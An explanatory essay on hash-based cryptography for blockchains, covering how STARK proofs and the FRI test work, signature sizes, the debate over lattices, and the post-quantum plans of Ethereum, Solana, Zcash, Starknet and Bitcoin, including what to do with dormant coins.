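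In the honest list, position 3 gives (15 − 16) ÷ 6 = −1/6, and position 4 gives (26 − 30) ÷ 24 = −1/6. The false list gives +1/6 at position 3 and −1/12 at position 4, which shows that it is false. A STARK makes many checks because a single check can miss the error, as it would at position 5, where the false list also gives −1/6.

The prover must not choose which positions are checked, so it computes them by hashing its own commitments, and it can't know them until it has committed to the list. It then opens those positions by revealing their values and the hashes that connect each one to the root.

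A dishonest prover could also publish a list that doesn't follow a simple curve. STARKs guard against this with a test called FRI, which Ben-Sasson and three colleagues published in 2018. The prover repeatedly folds the list in half, mixing the two halves in random proportions, until the result is short enough to read in full. A list that follows a simple curve still follows one after folding, while a badly wrong list almost certainly stays wrong.

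For a table of 1,000 entries extended to 8,000, two different curves of the right type agree at fewer than 1,000 places. A random check therefore misses the difference less than one time in eight, and 43 independent checks all miss it less than once in 2^128 attempts. The prover can also mix in random entries so that the opened positions reveal nothing about the table's contents. Networks that use proofs only to save work often omit this step.

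### What a STARK assumes

A STARK doesn't use elliptic curves or need a secret set-up of the kind behind the Zcash flaw of 2018. It needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, because a prover who found them could swap entries after publishing the root. A well-designed hash-based signature doesn't require this, so a discovery like the one that broke MD5 would be more serious for STARKs than for signatures. Security proofs for STARKs also usually treat the hash function's outputs as if they were perfectly random.

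Many designers also made an unproved assumption about how many checks are needed. The one-in-eight calculation works if the prover's list follows some curve exactly, but a cheat might publish a list that comes fairly close to several curves. Mathematicians have found it hard to determine how much that helps. With the list extended eightfold, they could prove that each check adds about 1.5 bits of security. These designers assumed the full 3 bits, relying on the proximity gaps conjecture. For 128 bits of security, this reduced the number of checks from 86 to 43 and made the proof around half as long.

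In November 2025, Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, and separately Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, disproved the strongest form of the conjecture. The same month, Ben-Sasson, Dan Carmon, Ulrich Haböck, Swastik Kopparty and Shubhangi Saraf improved the provable part and found limits on how far it could be extended. None of these results was an attack on a working system, and a weaker form of the conjecture could still be true. But designers who had counted on all 3 bits had to accept slightly less security or add checks.

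The Ethereum Foundation had offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for settling such questions, which COIN360, a crypto data site, mentions alongside an equal prize for research on Poseidon. In December 2025 the foundation asked teams building proofs for Ethereum to reach 128 bits of proven security by the end of 2026, without relying on the conjecture. The request is sensible, since longer proofs are better than dependence on mathematics that had just partly failed. The episode also shows that a "hash-based" system can still rely on algebra, because the curves in a STARK have plenty of structure even though the hash function may have little.

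### The cost in bytes

Hash-based signatures are large. The last column below shows roughly how many simple payments would fit in a block under Bitcoin's current rules, which count each byte of signature data as a quarter of a byte.

| Scheme | Mathematics | Public key | Signature | Payments per Bitcoin block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's present scheme | Elliptic curve | 33 bytes | about 70 bytes | about 7,100 |
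| BLS, used by Ethereum's validators | Elliptic curve | 48 bytes | 96 bytes | – |
| Falcon-512 | Lattice | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | about 2,000 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | about 950 |
| leanXMSS | Hash | 52 bytes | about 3,000 bytes | – |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | about 480 |

With SLH-DSA, a payment would take up about 15 times as much block space as it does now. Its fee would also be about 15 times as high if the price per byte stayed the same, but users would probably bid that price up because fewer payments would fit in each block.

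Much of that size comes from allowing 2^64 signatures from a single SLH-DSA key, far more than a wallet needs. *SPHINCS minus*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes smaller variants for people who will make far fewer payments. Everstake (2026), a company that runs validators, reports that one variant has a 3,704-byte signature and takes about 127,000 gas to check. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computing work. An ordinary payment uses 21,000 gas, about a sixth as much, but the proposal put the price of the check at as little as $0.07. Owners could adopt the variant through a smart contract without waiting for the network to change its rules.

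The problem is harder for Ethereum's validators, about 28,000 of whom vote in each 12-second slot. Their BLS signatures total about 2.7 megabytes, which the network can merge into very little data. leanXMSS signatures would total 84 megabytes, and the network can't merge them. The Foundation proposes publishing a zero-knowledge proof that all the signatures are valid. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, a page on the network's website, gives a compression factor of 250, which would reduce the 84 megabytes to about 0.3.

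Making that proof takes a lot of computing. If checking one signature takes about 160 hashes, the network would have to prove around 374,000 hashes a second. Danga reports that leanVM, the program the Foundation is developing for this, can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the hardware the researchers tested. That is enough in theory, but it leaves little capacity for the rest of the work.

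Hash-based proofs are also larger than competing proofs. Zcash's older Sapling pool uses elliptic-curve proofs of 192 bytes, while a STARK typically takes up tens or hundreds of kilobytes. This size is manageable for Starknet because one proof covers many payments. If a 100-kilobyte proof covers 10,000 payments, it adds only 10 bytes per payment. A private payment on Zcash has its own proof, so a proof of that size would add the full 100 kilobytes to each payment. Hash-based proofs therefore suit StarkWare's products much better than the private currency Ben-Sasson helped design.

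### The case for lattices

Falcon, which is lattice-based, would let Bitcoin fit about four times as many payments into a block as SLH-DSA would. Lattice-based signatures are also fast to check, and two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards use lattices.

Standard lattice schemes are compact partly because they use structured lattices. A plain lattice scheme would need a large grid of unrelated numbers in every public key. Designers shrink the key by publishing a short list of numbers and generating the rest by a fixed rule. Nobody has shown that this makes the standard schemes breakable, but it gives attackers a pattern they could try to exploit. After the AI-assisted attack on HAWK and the theoretical one announced in November, Ben-Sasson noted that Anthropic had lowered its own long-term confidence in structured lattices.

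Ethereum's researchers also prefer hashes for validators. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* notes that lattice signatures have been heavily studied, but that it is difficult to choose secure parameters for them. Blockchain designers have good reason to be cautious, because a scheme that fails is hard to replace on a public ledger.

Hash functions are enough for signatures, but there is no known way to build practical public-key encryption from them alone. In 1989, Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich gave strong theoretical evidence that no standard method could do so. When a user opens an exchange's website, the browser and the exchange have to agree on a secret key over a public connection. NIST's post-quantum standard for this uses lattices, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup based on error-correcting codes. Ben-Sasson's warning covers life online as well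 as crypto, so hash-based cryptography could protect only part of what he was worried about. His later support for keeping both kinds is more defensible.

A wallet could also require two signatures for every payment, one elliptic-curve and one hash-based. A thief would have to break both schemes or find a bug in both programs. The elliptic-curve signature would add only 64 bytes to the 3,704-byte hash-based signature.

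### What new mathematics would leave unrepaired

Hash-based signatures address only one of the four ways crypto security can fail, a break in elliptic-curve cryptography. They protect well against it, provided that owners have moved their coins to the new scheme before the break.

Hash-based signatures would not stop attacks on people and their devices. Someone who photographs a user's recovery phrase can rebuild a hash-based key as easily as an elliptic-curve one. No one has reported that the large thefts of 2026 involved breaking a signature scheme, so hash-based signatures probably wouldn't have prevented them.

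Hash-based cryptography wouldn't fix weak keys either. If a wallet generates its keys from too few possible starting values, as in the Milk Sad thefts, a thief can try them all, whatever signature scheme the wallet uses. XMSS also adds a new risk, because a wallet that loses track of which one-time keys it has used can reuse one and expose secret key material.

Hash-based cryptography does not fix faulty software. A faulty lending contract stays faulty when its users sign differently, and a STARK program can omit a necessary rule just as Orchard's circuit did. The change could even weaken security for a while because it requires a lot of new code. Developers can reduce that risk with formal verification, and *SPHINCS minus* reports signature checkers proved correct in Lean. But a wallet maker rushing to meet a deadline may not have time for that.

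### Ethereum's plan

Ethereum has the most detailed timetable. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), published in September, sets a target of protecting user accounts, validator votes and the data that other networks post to Ethereum by December 2029. The target assumes that a dangerous quantum computer could exist as early as 2030, which the Foundation calls deliberately aggressive. It is sometimes confused with an earlier date, December 2028. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026) explains that Justin Drake gave that date as a personal hope at a conference on November 3, and that he meant protection against AI as well as quantum computers.

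Even the 2029 target will be hard to meet. Full protection comes with the fifth major upgrade after the one planned for December 2026, so developers would have to ship an upgrade every 7.2 months for three years. The Foundation has a fallback that needs only three upgrades, one a year. It would keep Ethereum running through a quantum emergency, but with weaker guarantees that researchers are still defining.

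Accounts can switch signature schemes sooner than validators. The EIP-8141 proposal, scheduled for the upgrade after December's, would let each owner choose a scheme, and developers could add more without changing the whole network each time. This is close to the ability to switch that Ben-Sasson recommends. Validators can't choose individually because they all have to use the same scheme. They would register their new keys long before using them, so they have time to prepare their equipment. The Defiant's *Ethereum researchers lay out post quantum key registry* reports that each new key would be only four bytes longer than the present one, so registering roughly a million of them would be easy.

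The Foundation promised to treat its date as fixed until January 2027 and then to review progress in quantum computing with outside experts. It wrote that plan before the NSA's warning in December. If AI has already weakened elliptic curves, a review of quantum computing would not cover that threat.

### Solana, Zcash, Starknet and Bitcoin

Solana is targeting a much earlier date, March 2027, for securing users' assets, according to Baird (2026) in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*. It has reason to hurry because an ordinary Solana address is the public key itself, so even a fresh address gives Eve a key to attack. Signature size is a particular obstacle because the network long limited a whole transaction to 1,232 bytes, less than a single ML-DSA signature. Since January 2025, owners have been able to use an optional vault that protects coins with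 Winternitz signatures.

Zcash's developers aim to introduce quantum-resistant signatures in December, according to Baird. The signatures would protect ownership, but counterfeiters would attack the proofs, which still depend on elliptic curves. Rivas (2026), in *What Is Quantum Computing and Can It Break Crypto?*, reports that Shielded Labs expects to choose a direction for its wider post-quantum work by the end of January 2027. On November 26, another development team, Zakura, urged the network to retire the Sapling pool sooner because of speculation about mathematical breakthroughs at AI companies. Zakura estimated that Sapling held about 400,000 ZEC, and a public dashboard showed about 307,000 the next day. Rivas rightly does not treat the difference as proof that owners withdrew their coins, since Zakura's figure is an estimate.

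Starknet's proofs are already hash-based, but its standard wallets have signed payments with an elliptic curve. Starknet treats every account as a smart contract, so owners can change to another signature scheme more easily than on most networks. But it relies on Ethereum for its final security, so it can't be fully protected until Ethereum is. Starknet was among the networks that described their plans on December 3.

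Bitcoin has no foundation that can set a date. Its main proposal, BIP-360, entered the official collection of drafts in February 2026. It would create a type of address that commits only to a hash tree of the conditions for spending, which keeps the public key off the ledger until the owner pays someone. The proposal doesn't include a post-quantum signature, so an attacker could still target the key while a payment waits for confirmation, and preventing that would take another proposal. BIP-360 is a "soft fork", which older software can tolerate, so this step wouldn't need the hard fork that Ben-Sasson predicted.

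### Coins that nobody moves

New addresses protect only the coins that owners send to them. Rivas cites a count of 7.23 million bitcoin with visible public keys, or 35.9 percent of all those issued, which is somewhat higher than Glassnode's count. Exchanges and other active owners can move their coins, but many of those at Bitcoin's oldest addresses probably belong to people who have died or lost their keys. Ethereum's problem is far smaller. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* puts vulnerable dormant funds at about 0.1 percent, but Ethereum's users haven't agreed on what to do either.

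If a network does nothing, whoever first breaks the curve can take those coins and sell them. Freezing the coins takes property from any owner who missed the deadline, such as a prisoner or an heir who hasn't yet found the recovery phrase. In July 2025, the Bitcoin developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed a gradual freeze. About three years after BIP-360 took effect, the network would refuse payments to vulnerable addresses, and two years later it would stop accepting the old signatures. Many Bitcoin users object to any rule that can make someone's coins unspendable.

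STARKs offer a partial remedy. Buterin (2024), in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency*, argued that Ethereum could recover even from a sudden attack with a fairly simple hard fork and new wallet software. The plan relies on the fact that modern wallets derive each private key by hashing a recovery phrase. A thief who calculates Bob's private key from his public key still doesn't know the phrase. The network could stop accepting the old signatures and require a STARK proving that Bob knows the phrase, without revealing it. Bob could provide this proof years later, so a freeze on his funds need not be permanent.

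The method can't help owners whose keys didn't come from a phrase. Bitcoin's developers introduced that way of making keys in 2012 and 2013, after Satoshi Nakamoto had left the project. Whoever owns the roughly 1.7 million bitcoin at the oldest addresses would have to move them before the mathematics protecting them is broken. Otherwise, the network would have to choose between freezing the coins and letting a thief take them.
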